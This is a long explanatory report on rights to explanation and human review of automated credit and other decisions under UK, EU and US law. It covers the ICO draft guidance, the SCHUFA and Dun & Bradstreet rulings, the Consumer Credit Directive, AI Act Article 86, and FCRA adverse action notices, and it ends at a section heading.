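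The draft is stricter about reviewers than the table suggests. Authority to change the decision appears under "should", but a review by someone without that authority could never change the result, so it would also fail the "must". Organisations have more discretion over training and access to the original data. For example, a lender could give its reviewer the power to approve loans but only a summary of the bureau file. This would go against good practice. The ICO says that human intervention "cannot be tokenistic", so whether the lender was also breaking the law would depend on whether the review was more than a token one.

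The ICO's guidance does not distinguish clearly between "should" and "must" in places. The ICO says organisations should explain how and why they reached a decision about the specific person, then shortly afterwards says they must give a concise explanation of the rationale. The final version needs to make clear whether this explanation is mandatory, so that an applicant who gets a one-line refusal knows whether she can demand more.

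### Why spot checks don't count

Suppose the lender has a loan officer re-examine one in every 50 automated refusals. The ICO says this doesn't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person exercises that right after receiving information about the decision. The lender chooses the sample, so the woman with the wrong phone bill has a one-in-50 chance of a review that she can't request and may never hear about. Even if the officer picks her file, he won't have her evidence that the bill belongs to someone else.

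Spot checks also don't turn automated decisions into human ones. The ICO says in another chapter of the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that a person with the necessary authority and training should assess every decision before the organisation applies it. If a person checks only one application in 50, the other 49 applicants have no human involvement in their decisions. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. But an HR manager who looks at the clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness is making the decision herself, even though software flagged the employee.

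Checking a sample is a good way to find errors, and the ICO's older guidance recommended it for detecting bias, but a lender can't offer it in place of a review on request.

The same chapter could leave some people without any of these safeguards. The ICO says a decision has to involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and that software which merely applies a rule already set by a human isn't making a decision. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Slaughter and May, a law firm, takes this to mean that such systems fall outside the rules.

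That is reasonable for payment cards, but an agency running a scheme like Robodebt might try the same argument, because officials had written every rule its software applied. The argument ought to fail because the software analysed each person's income record to work out whether they owed money, and the ICO lists setting tax liabilities and issuing penalties among the decisions with legal effects. Articles 22A to 22D also contain no exception for simple software. But an agency could still cite the passage to avoid the safeguards, so the ICO would do well to add an example of a fixed-rule benefit calculation that counts as a decision.

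### One month, when the harm takes hours

When someone makes representations, asks for human intervention or contests a decision, the organisation must act without undue delay and at the latest within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person within the first month and explain why it needs the extra time. The ICO notes that people often exercise all three rights in a single challenge, so one message should be enough to begin the one-month period.

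These limits come from the general rules for data protection requests, and they suit a request for a copy of a file better than they suit some automated decisions. The draft gives the example of a bank whose software freezes an account over suspected fraud. Suppose it freezes a man's account on the evening of 30 April, the day before his rent is due, and he asks for a review within the hour. The bank must act by 30 May at the latest, or by 30 July with an extension, and by 30 July he may have missed three rent payments.

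His best argument is that the month is a maximum. If a trained employee could clear the fraud alert in 20 minutes, leaving it in a queue for three weeks is hard to describe as acting without undue delay. A routine alert is also unlikely to be complex enough to justify an extension. But no fixed number of hours or days counts as "undue", and he would probably be making this argument after the damage was done. Article 22C doesn't require the bank to unfreeze the account, even partly, while it reviews the case.

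The delay matters more when the organisation cannot undo the harm later. In another of the ICO's examples, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift. If it wrongly marks her as unproductive, her employer can make up the difference a month later, although she has to manage on less until then. In a further example, a lettings platform automatically decides whether someone may rent a high-value property. If a reviewer takes four weeks to overturn a refusal, the property may already have gone to someone else.

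In its advice on letting people make representations, the ICO tells organisations to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects of a decision "within a certain timeframe", but it doesn't set a shorter deadline for urgent cases. Ministers could set one, because Article 22D allows regulations about "how and when" organisations must provide the safeguards. A rule requiring same-day access to a reviewer when a bank freezes an account would fit within that power. Until such a rule exists, how quickly the man gets his rent money back depends largely on how the bank staffs its review team.

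### A complaint is a different request

Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to handle data protection complaints themselves. The 2025 Act requires them to give people a way to complain, such as an electronic form, and to tell each complainant the outcome.

Someone who complains under this duty alleges that the organisation broke data protection law, while someone who requests human intervention asks for a decision to be looked at again and doesn't have to allege a breach. If the loan applicant fills in the complaint form, the lender's privacy team might investigate how the lender obtained her bureau file, conclude that it acted lawfully, and tell her so. The lender would have dealt with her complaint, but the refusal would stand because nobody with authority over lending had reconsidered her application. Conversely, a reviewer might approve the loan without anyone looking into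 why the lender failed to disclose its data source.

The complaints duty also covers decisions that aren't automated. If a loan officer relies on the same wrong phone bill to refuse someone a loan, the applicant has no right to human intervention under Article 22C, but can complain that the lender used inaccurate data.

A website with a single "complain about your data" button may therefore send people to the wrong team. The lender could offer two clearly labelled options, or have staff read each message and pass on any request to reconsider a decision. Having staff read the messages is safer, because few applicants will know the legal difference between a data complaint and a request for review. A woman who writes "this debt isn't mine, please look again" has asked for a review, whichever form she used.

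People who can't resolve a problem with the organisation can complain to the regulator, but it may not act. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and had threatened it with legal action. The critics compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". If they are right, the quality of an organisation's own review process matters more, because it may be the only review a person gets without going to court.

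### The argument over looser rules

The government argues that the old rules got in the way of useful automation. Its summary describes the new framework as "more permissive" and says the Act's data protection changes are meant to simplify the rules for organisations and encourage innovation. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* adds that the government considered the old provisions too complex, and that automation lets organisations decide large numbers of cases faster and more consistently. On this view, people lose little because they can still get an explanation and a human review, and some gain because the four safeguards apply whatever the lawful basis.

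The objection to the new rules is that they mainly protect people who challenge decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Unlike a prohibition, which can protect even someone who never reads the decision letter, a right of challenge requires people to notice the decision, suspect a mistake and find the contact route. EDRi made a similar objection to the European Commission's plan for Article 22. Robodebt shows how serious the problem can be, since most people in its pilot never responded. The safeguards also don't help when an organisation doesn't realise it is making automated decisions, which the ICO found was the case with several employers.

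The old prohibition was weaker than this contrast suggests, because its exceptions for contract and consent already covered a lot of online lending. For people applying for those loans, the reform removes little protection and adds a clearer right to an explanation. The objection is stronger where the reform allows automation that was previously unlawful, especially if the people affected are unlikely to complain.

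Another concern is that ministers could narrow the range of decisions that the safeguards cover, although they can change the safeguards themselves only to tighten them, by adding measures, setting further requirements or ruling out inadequate methods. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* points out that the Act leaves "meaningful" human involvement undefined, and Article 22D lets the Secretary of State clarify it through regulations. If regulations declared that a quick human sign-off was meaningful in, say, benefit cases, those decisions would no longer be solely automated and claimants would lose all four safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve such regulations, and ministers could equally declare that a quick sign-off is not enough.

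Slaughter and May concludes from the draft guidance that the reform is not "a green flag" for a more relaxed approach, because organisations still need rigorous processes and documentation. That is a fair reading, but the ICO can still change the draft.

### Final guidance and the statutory code

The ICO has repeatedly pushed back its final guidance on automated decisions. An earlier version of its *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gave spring 2026 as the publication date. In August, Arnold & Porter still expected the guidance that summer. A later version of the page gives winter 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

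Until the regulator finalises its new guidance, organisations have a draft that may change and an older version written for a law that no longer applies. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator will withdraw the older version only then. A lender designing a refusal page faces less uncertainty than this suggests, because both versions advise telling people how to get a review when giving them the decision, and call for a qualified reviewer who can change the decision.

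Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which must cover children's data. An independent panel will review the draft, though not on matters of national security. In the spring, Leiu expected the ICO to publish the code by the end of 2026, but by August Arnold & Porter didn't expect it to take effect until 2027. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported that the regulator would use responses to an autumn consultation in writing the code. The consultation covers AI agents, which can book, buy or share data on someone's behalf.

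The code will not create new legal duties. In an April letter to a parliamentary committee, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), the minister Ian Murray described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing law. But it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance. Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the regulator when enforcing the law. If the code advises putting a link to a reviewer on the page that delivers the decision, and a lender leaves it out, a refused applicant could cite the omission in court as evidence that the lender had not enabled her to obtain human intervention.

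## Credit scores in the European Union: who must explain and who must review

A refused borrower may have to deal with three organisations, each of which can solve only part of her problem. Take the woman with the wrong phone bill again, but suppose that the credit bureau now calculates the score itself and sends the lender only the result:

1. A phone company reports to the bureau that a customer hasn't paid a bill.
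2. The bureau confuses that customer with a woman of the same name and puts the bill in her file.
3. She applies for a loan, and the bureau's software turns her file into a score of 410, which it sends to the lender.
4. The lender's software refuses her because it accepts only scores of 450 or more.

An employee of the lender can see that the applicant scored 410 and needed 450, but not why she scored 410. The credit bureau can see the phone bill and remove it, but can't grant her a loan. Only the phone company's records show whose bill it was.

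Under the GDPR, the controller that makes an automated decision has to explain the logic behind it. When a lender uses a bureau's credit score, the bureau could say that it had made no decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

### SCHUFA: when the score counts as a decision

A borrower in Germany challenged this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in 2023. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the credit bureau involved. SCHUFA scores people by assuming they will behave as others with the same characteristics did.

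A lender refused the borrower, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to tell her which elements went into the score or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

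OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

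The court also reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made the decision. The bank couldn't give her one either, because it generally wouldn't have the information. Companies could then get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

In its ruling, the CJEU confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a bureau whose clients draw strongly on its scores needs one of the article's three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception for SCHUFA, a provision of German data protection law. The court had serious doubts about this provision, which regulates how companies use scores but not how bureaus produce them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision met the requirements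 for an exception. If it didn't, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

Under the ruling, the woman with the phone bill can ask the bureau to explain the score. She has a right to know the source of the bill whether or not the bureau makes decisions. She can also ask someone at the bureau to review the score, because the CJEU said that any national law permitting such scoring must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. But the bureau's reviewer can only correct the file and recalculate the score, not approve the loan.

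The ruling does not release the lender from its own duties. If the lender's software automatically refuses an applicant because of a low score, the lender is also making an automated decision and must give the applicant a review of it. But if a loan officer looks at each application and has real discretion, yet nearly always follows the score, the score may be an automated decision while the refusal is not. The GDPR would then give the applicant a right to human intervention only at the credit bureau.

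### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU didn't say how much weight a lender must give a score for the score to count as a decision. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, pointed out. If another court heard evidence that a lender treats the score as one of 20 factors and often lends to people who score badly, it could conclude that the score was not a decision.

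This makes the test awkward to apply. A bureau may sell the same score to a bank that follows it almost every time and to a shop that barely looks at it, so the score would count as a decision only for the bank. The bureau may not know how each client uses the score, and the applicant won't. The simplest solution is for the bureau to explain its scores to anyone who asks, since it must be able to explain them to some of its clients' customers anyway.

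### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the bureau must explain

*SCHUFA* established that a credit bureau can owe an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. That question reached the CJEU from Vienna in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK because, according to an automated assessment by the credit scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, she was not creditworthy enough.

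CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that it didn't have to tell her any more because of a trade secret. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR, either by not explaining the logic or at least by not giving sufficient reasons why it couldn't.

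That ruling was final, but CK still didn't get her explanation. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
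- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company had given her true information. She had good reason to check, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

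In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

The court based this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. So a formula alone would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step, because most people couldn't use them. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

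That kind of explanation would work well for the loan applicant. If the bureau told her, "Without the unpaid phone bill, your score would have been 480," she would know what to correct and that the correction would take her past the lender's threshold of 450. It would be less useful to someone whose score was low because of her age or address. That person could use it to argue that the factor was unfair or irrelevant, but she would have nothing to correct.

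The judgment also deals with CK's contradictory scores. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she was entitled to see the one it sent. The company also had to explain how it had reached that result and why the two differed. A bureau therefore can't satisfy the right by describing a model in general terms or supplying a score that its client never used.

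The ruling is less helpful on data sources. The Vienna court had specifically asked whether the explanation must include "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables", but the CJEU answered a more general question about the procedure and principles and did not expressly address origin. A bureau could explain that an unpaid bill lowered the applicant's score by 70 points without naming the phone company that reported it. The applicant should therefore ask the bureau for its sources as well as an explanation, and cite Article 15(1)(g) for the sources.

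### When a company claims a trade secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that isn't generally known to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a scoring model could well qualify, and a competitor that obtained them could copy years of work. The GDPR's recitals say that the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but that protecting them shouldn't lead to a person being refused all information.

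SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet each relied on secrecy and decided for itself what to withhold. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Staff of the authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, and courts can restrict access to documents and hearings, so the company can make its case without publishing the model.

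This weighing has to happen case by case. The court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when that access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The solution is sensible because it lets someone independent check a claim of secrecy that the applicant cannot check herself. It also allows partial disclosure. For example, an authority might let the bureau keep its formula secret but order it to tell the applicant that the phone bill was the main reason for her low score.

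The weakness of this process is that it can be slow. The judgment doesn't specify who has to start it, so if a bureau refuses, the applicant will probably have to complain to the authority herself. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract, and someone who needs a loan this month can't wait years.

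### The Consumer Credit Directive: rights against the lender

The two rulings mainly concern the bureau, while new rules on consumer lending address the lender. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages. Member states had to pass implementing laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

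A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on a private lender. The applicant has to rely on her own country's implementing law, and if her government is late in passing it, she may have to use the GDPR and older credit law instead. The implementing laws should be much the same across the EU, because countries may depart from the directive's rules only where it allows them to.

The right to a human is in Article 18(8) of the European Union directive. It applies whenever the assessment of someone's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing doesn't have to be the sole basis for the decision, so the right also covers the case of the loan officer who follows the score. The applicant can request and obtain human intervention from the lender, which consists of the right to:

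- get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- express her own point of view;
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The explanation should include the main variables, according to a recital. The lender therefore needs information that, as the CJEU observed, it generally doesn't have. The practical solution is for lenders to require explanations in their contracts with bureaus. If the bureau sent "410, main reason: unpaid telecoms debt" instead of "410", the lender could answer the applicant's question and its reviewer would know what to check.

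The directive also improves the refusal notice. Under Article 18(9), a lender must tell an applicant without delay that it has refused her. If automated processing played a part, the lender must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The natural reading is that all of this belongs in one message, although the article applies "without delay" only to the news of the refusal. This is firmer than the ICO's draft guidance in the UK, which says an organisation "should" explain the contact route when it delivers the decision. However, the directive doesn't require a link or a phone number on the refusal page.

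Under Article 19(6), a lender that refuses someone on the basis of a credit database must tell her the result of the search, the details of the database and the categories of data it took into account, without undue delay and free of charge. The requirement to disclose the categories of data is new. The previous directive already required the result and the details of the database, so EU credit law had partly closed the gap that the GDPR leaves at the moment of refusal.

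The applicant should now learn from the refusal that the lender consulted a particular bureau and looked at, say, payment defaults. But a lender might still argue that it bought a score rather than consulted a database, or that it refused her because of her income as well as her file. Both arguments are weak when the score came from the bureau's database and decided the case, but the wording doesn't rule them out. The lender also has to identify only the database, not whoever supplied the entry, so she has to ask the bureau to find the phone company.

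With a separate organisation responsible for each step, she may find it easiest to work from a list:

| What she needs | Whom to ask | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the bureau | The lender, which should tell her when it refuses | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 19(6) |
| Who reported the phone bill | The bureau | GDPR, Article 15(1)(g) |
| How the bill affected her score | The lender; also the bureau, if the lender draws strongly on the score | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8); GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
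| A correction to her file | The bureau | GDPR, Article 16; complaint procedure under Consumer Credit Directive, Article 19(8) |
| A new decision on the loan | The lender | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8); also GDPR, Article 22(3), if the refusal was solely automated |

She doesn't have to complete these steps in order. If the lender refuses her on 1 December and she asks the bureau for its sources the same day, the bureau can take until 1 January to answer, or until 1 March if the request is complex. It would be quicker to send the lender a letter from the phone company confirming that the account isn't hers, and to ask for a review at once. The lender has to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information, verify it appropriately, and not rely exclusively on her credit history. A reviewer would find it hard to justify ignoring the letter until the bureau had updated the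 score.

### What the directive leaves out

Article 18(8) sets no deadline for the review and doesn't expressly require a reviewer with authority to change the result. Under a recital, a review need not lead to a loan. That is reasonable, since some applicants can't afford one, but a lender could abuse it by having a junior employee confirm every refusal. National authorities would have to infer from the word "review" that someone must be able to reach a different decision.

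Other provisions help a little. Lenders must keep a record of the information they used, so a reviewer should be able to see it, and must ensure that their staff have adequate knowledge of how credit works. They may not tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number of applications those staff accept. That rule exists to prevent reckless lending, and it doesn't stop a manager from counting overturned refusals as errors, which is the incentive problem that Binns and Gallo raised.

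People who are offered a loan on worse terms receive less information than people who are refused one. If an incorrect phone bill leads a lender to offer a borrower 14 per cent interest instead of 7, the lender hasn't rejected her application, so the rules on refusal notices and database details don't apply. Article 13 requires the lender to tell her that the offer is personalised on the basis of automated processing, and she can ask for an explanation and a review of the assessment. But nobody has to tell her which bureau's file raised her rate unless she asks.

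The directive also requires that consumers be told within 30 days when credit arrears are registered against them in a database. This warning could let people correct a file before they apply for anything. It might not help in this case, because an ordinary phone bill may not count as credit, and a bureau that had confused two customers could send the warning to the wrong one.

The directive would probably not help CK herself. Its recitals exclude contracts for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments, and an ordinary mobile phone contract fits that description. She would still depend on the GDPR and the two court rulings.

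### A person instead of a chatbot

A separate directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), gives people a right to reach a human when they buy financial services online. Countries had to pass the necessary laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026. As with the Consumer Credit Directive, customers rely on their own country's version of the law.

The European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts* (2023) adds this right to the EU's general consumer rights directive as Article 16d(3). If a company uses online tools to explain its products, a customer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information the company gave before the contract. The recitals describe the tools as fully automated ones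 such as chatbots and robo-advice, and say that help before signing should be free and available during business hours. After signing, a customer might have a justified case when renewing the contract or facing major difficulties, as long as helping wouldn't place an undue burden on the company.

This is more specific about access than the GDPR, which doesn't mention business hours, language or chatbots. But the right exists to help customers understand what they are about to buy, and the employee who answers doesn't need the power to change a decision. Someone refused by a bank's software could use this right to ask a person what a product involves, but not to demand that the person reconsider the refusal.

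Article 16d, the chatbot provision, probably doesn't apply to the €8,000 loan. It doesn't apply when another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules about explaining the product, and the Consumer Credit Directive has such rules in Article 12. Article 16d is mainly meant for services without them.

Another new provision, Article 16e, has no such exception. It bars companies from using website design to manipulate customers when they conclude financial contracts. National laws must address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking customers to reconsider a choice, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. A lender that hid the option to speak to a person behind repeated offers of its chatbot might break a rule against the first. But Article 16e concerns the conclusion of contracts, so it is unclear whether it applies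 to a page that someone sees after a refusal.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and treats those that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. Under Article 86, people affected by a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

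The article places the duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which for a loan is normally the lender. Like the Consumer Credit Directive, and unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a person took part. It adds a duty to explain the AI's role. A lender would have to say, for instance, whether the software refused the application outright or made a recommendation that a loan officer followed.

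Article 86 of the AI Act adds fairly little for credit decisions. Its third paragraph limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law doesn't already provide it, and the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles applicants to an explanation from the lender. The article matters more for services outside that directive. Article 86 contains no right to a review and no duty to name data sources.

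Its application date is also somewhat unclear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Those sections set out which systems count as high-risk and most of the duties of the companies that make and use them.

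Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't cover, so on its plain wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a lender could argue that no credit scoring system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply in December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover any of them yet. The delay also creates a practical problem. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says that deployers are supposed to get the information they need for an explanation from the system's maker, through the instructions required by Article 13. Article 13 is among the postponed provisions. Until a court or the Commission settles whether Article 86 already applies to credit scoring, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and mention Article 86 only as an additional ground.

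### Gaming and cost

Besides trade secrecy, lenders and bureaus have two objections to explaining scores. One is that people will game the scores. If applicants learn that the model favours people who have had the same bank account for ten years, some may keep an old account open without becoming more likely to repay. The score would then predict defaults less well, and the lender might raise its prices for everyone.

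How serious gaming is depends on the factor. Someone who improves her score by paying bills on time has done what the lender wants. A model that relies on the type of phone an applicant uses is easier to game, but also harder to justify. Correcting a file that includes someone else's phone bill makes the score more accurate, so it isn't gaming. The right as the CJEU defines it also limits the danger, because explaining the reasons in one person's case reveals much less than disclosing the whole formula. A bureau with evidence that even this explanation would help fraudsters can present that evidence to the authority or court that weighs its claim to secrecy.

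The other objection is cost. The law firm Stibbe predicted in *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling would have a significant impact on organisations that use AI for automated decisions. These organisations have to write explanations that customers understand, renegotiate contracts with vendors and employ reviewers. An hour of an employee's time could use up much of the profit on a contract worth €10 a month, or €240 over two years.

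But only some people ask for a review. The lender in the UK example gets 200 requests a year from 10,000 refusals. At half an hour each, the reviews take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one employee's time. If all 10,000 people asked, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three people for a year. By Binns and Gallo's reasoning, the lender can keep the number of requests down with a clear refusal notice. It can also recover some of the cost, because it gains a customer when a reviewer finds that a creditworthy applicant was refused over someone else's bill.

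The cost objection is strongest for very small loans. The Consumer Credit Directive now covers credit below €200, and it lets countries relax some of the rules on advertising and contract information for such loans. The recital describing this option doesn't include the right to a review among those rules. A lender can reasonably spend less time on a €60 purchase than on an €8,000 loan, as long as the reviewer reads what the customer sent and can change the result.

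## The United States: notices that name the source, and California's human appeal

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the company that supplied the report and give its phone number. This applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision. But the reporting company can only correct its own file, and the Act doesn't require the lender to reconsider the application. From 1 January 2027, new California regulations push businesses to offer an appeal to a person who can overturn an automated decision, but they are much vaguer about telling people where the data came from.

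### What goes into an adverse action notice

A company owes someone an adverse action notice when it refuses them credit, insurance, a job or a tenancy, or treats them worse in some other way, at least partly because of a *consumer report*. This is the Act's term for a report from a *consumer reporting agency*, such as a credit bureau or a background-check firm. The company can give the notice orally, in writing or electronically. According to the official text on GovInfo, the federal government's document service, and Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures*, a compliance guide, it has to include:

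- the fact that the company has made an adverse decision;
- any credit score it used, with the range of possible scores, the main factors that lowered this one, its date and who supplied it;
- the name, address and telephone number of the agency that supplied the report, with a toll-free number if the agency keeps files nationwide;
- a statement that the agency "did not make the decision to take the adverse action" and can't give the specific reasons for it;
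- the person's right to a free copy of the report, if they ask within 60 days;
- their right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in the report with the agency.

Suppose the woman with the wrong phone bill lives in Ohio and applies for a loan of $8,000. The lender refuses her on 1 March and emails her the notice the same day. She calls the bureau's toll-free number and asks for her file. The Act requires the bureau to disclose the sources of the information in her file, so she learns which phone company reported the unpaid bill. Under the GDPR alone, she might have waited a month to learn even the bureau's name.

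She disputes the bill. The bureau has to notify the phone company within five business days and finish investigating within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more evidence in the meantime. So it should finish by 31 March, or by 15 April at the latest. If the bureau can't verify the entry, it must delete it.

A mixed-up file is hard to dispute, though, because the phone company does have a customer of that name who owes it money. If the bureau only asks whether the debt is genuine, the phone company will truthfully confirm it and the entry will stay. The bureau has to compare other details, such as dates of birth or addresses, and it would help for her to send both.

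If the bureau deletes the bill, she can ask it to inform the lender, which received her report within the past six months, but the lender can ignore the message. She can apply again, and with a clean file she will probably get the loan, but at whatever interest rate the lender is offering by then. Some American card issuers voluntarily run phone lines for reconsidering refusals. In Europe the bureau and the lender divide responsibility in much the same way, but she can demand that the lender review its decision.

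The duty to name the source also depends on who the source is. If a lender refuses an applicant because of information from a shop, it doesn't have to name the shop, because the shop isn't a consumer reporting agency. It has to disclose only the nature of the information, and only if the applicant asks for the reasons in writing within 60 days.

A borrower who gets a worse deal learns more than she would under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. The law firm Seyfarth notes that there is no adverse action if the borrower accepts a lender's counteroffer, so a woman who takes the loan at 14 per cent instead of 7 gets no adverse action notice. But a separate provision of the Act generally requires the lender to send her a *risk-based pricing notice* that names the bureau, unless the lender discloses credit scores to all its applicants.

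### Reasons, and the withdrawn guidance on AI models

An applicant who knows which bureau to call also needs to know what to look for in a long file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), an anti-discrimination law, addresses this. Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to notify her of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, the lender must give the name, address and phone number of the person or office that will supply them.

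A lender can't simply tell a rejected applicant that she fell short of its qualifying score. Regulation B's sample form lists possible reasons, including "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", which would be enough to prompt her to look for an unpaid debt. The office that supplies the reasons is the closest thing in federal credit law to a contact at the lender, but its staff must only explain the refusal and don't have to reconsider it.

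Machine-learning models make this harder, because they may use data that nobody had in mind when drafting the form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed the problem in two circulars. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders that used complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons, even if a black-box model made those reasons difficult to identify, as the mortgage news site DSNews reported. In a 2023 circular, later printed in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders could not simply tick boxes on the sample form when none of them accurately described the reason.

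The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on 2 April 2026, still lists them as withdrawn and includes no active guidance on adverse action notices for AI models. Also on 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew three other documents that bear directly on the case of the woman in Ohio: an opinion on bureaus that match records by name only, another on what bureaus must disclose from their files, and a circular on how they should investigate disputes.

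The law itself hasn't changed. ECOA and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons, and under the regulation's official commentary, lenders must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a model lowered someone's score because of the type of phone they own, the lender can't tick "insufficient income" instead. The FCRA still requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, and matching people by name alone is hard to reconcile with that duty.

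The law firm Krieg DeVault summarised the CFPB's position as being that even lawful guidance should go unless it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance, so the withdrawal does not show that the CFPB thought the circulars were wrong. Borrowers have mainly lost regulatory pressure on lenders. Morgan Lewis notes that the CFPB has also dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, so the regulator is less likely to challenge a lender that ticks the closest reason on a form instead of giving the actual one.

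### The Eightfold lawsuit: is an applicant score a consumer report?

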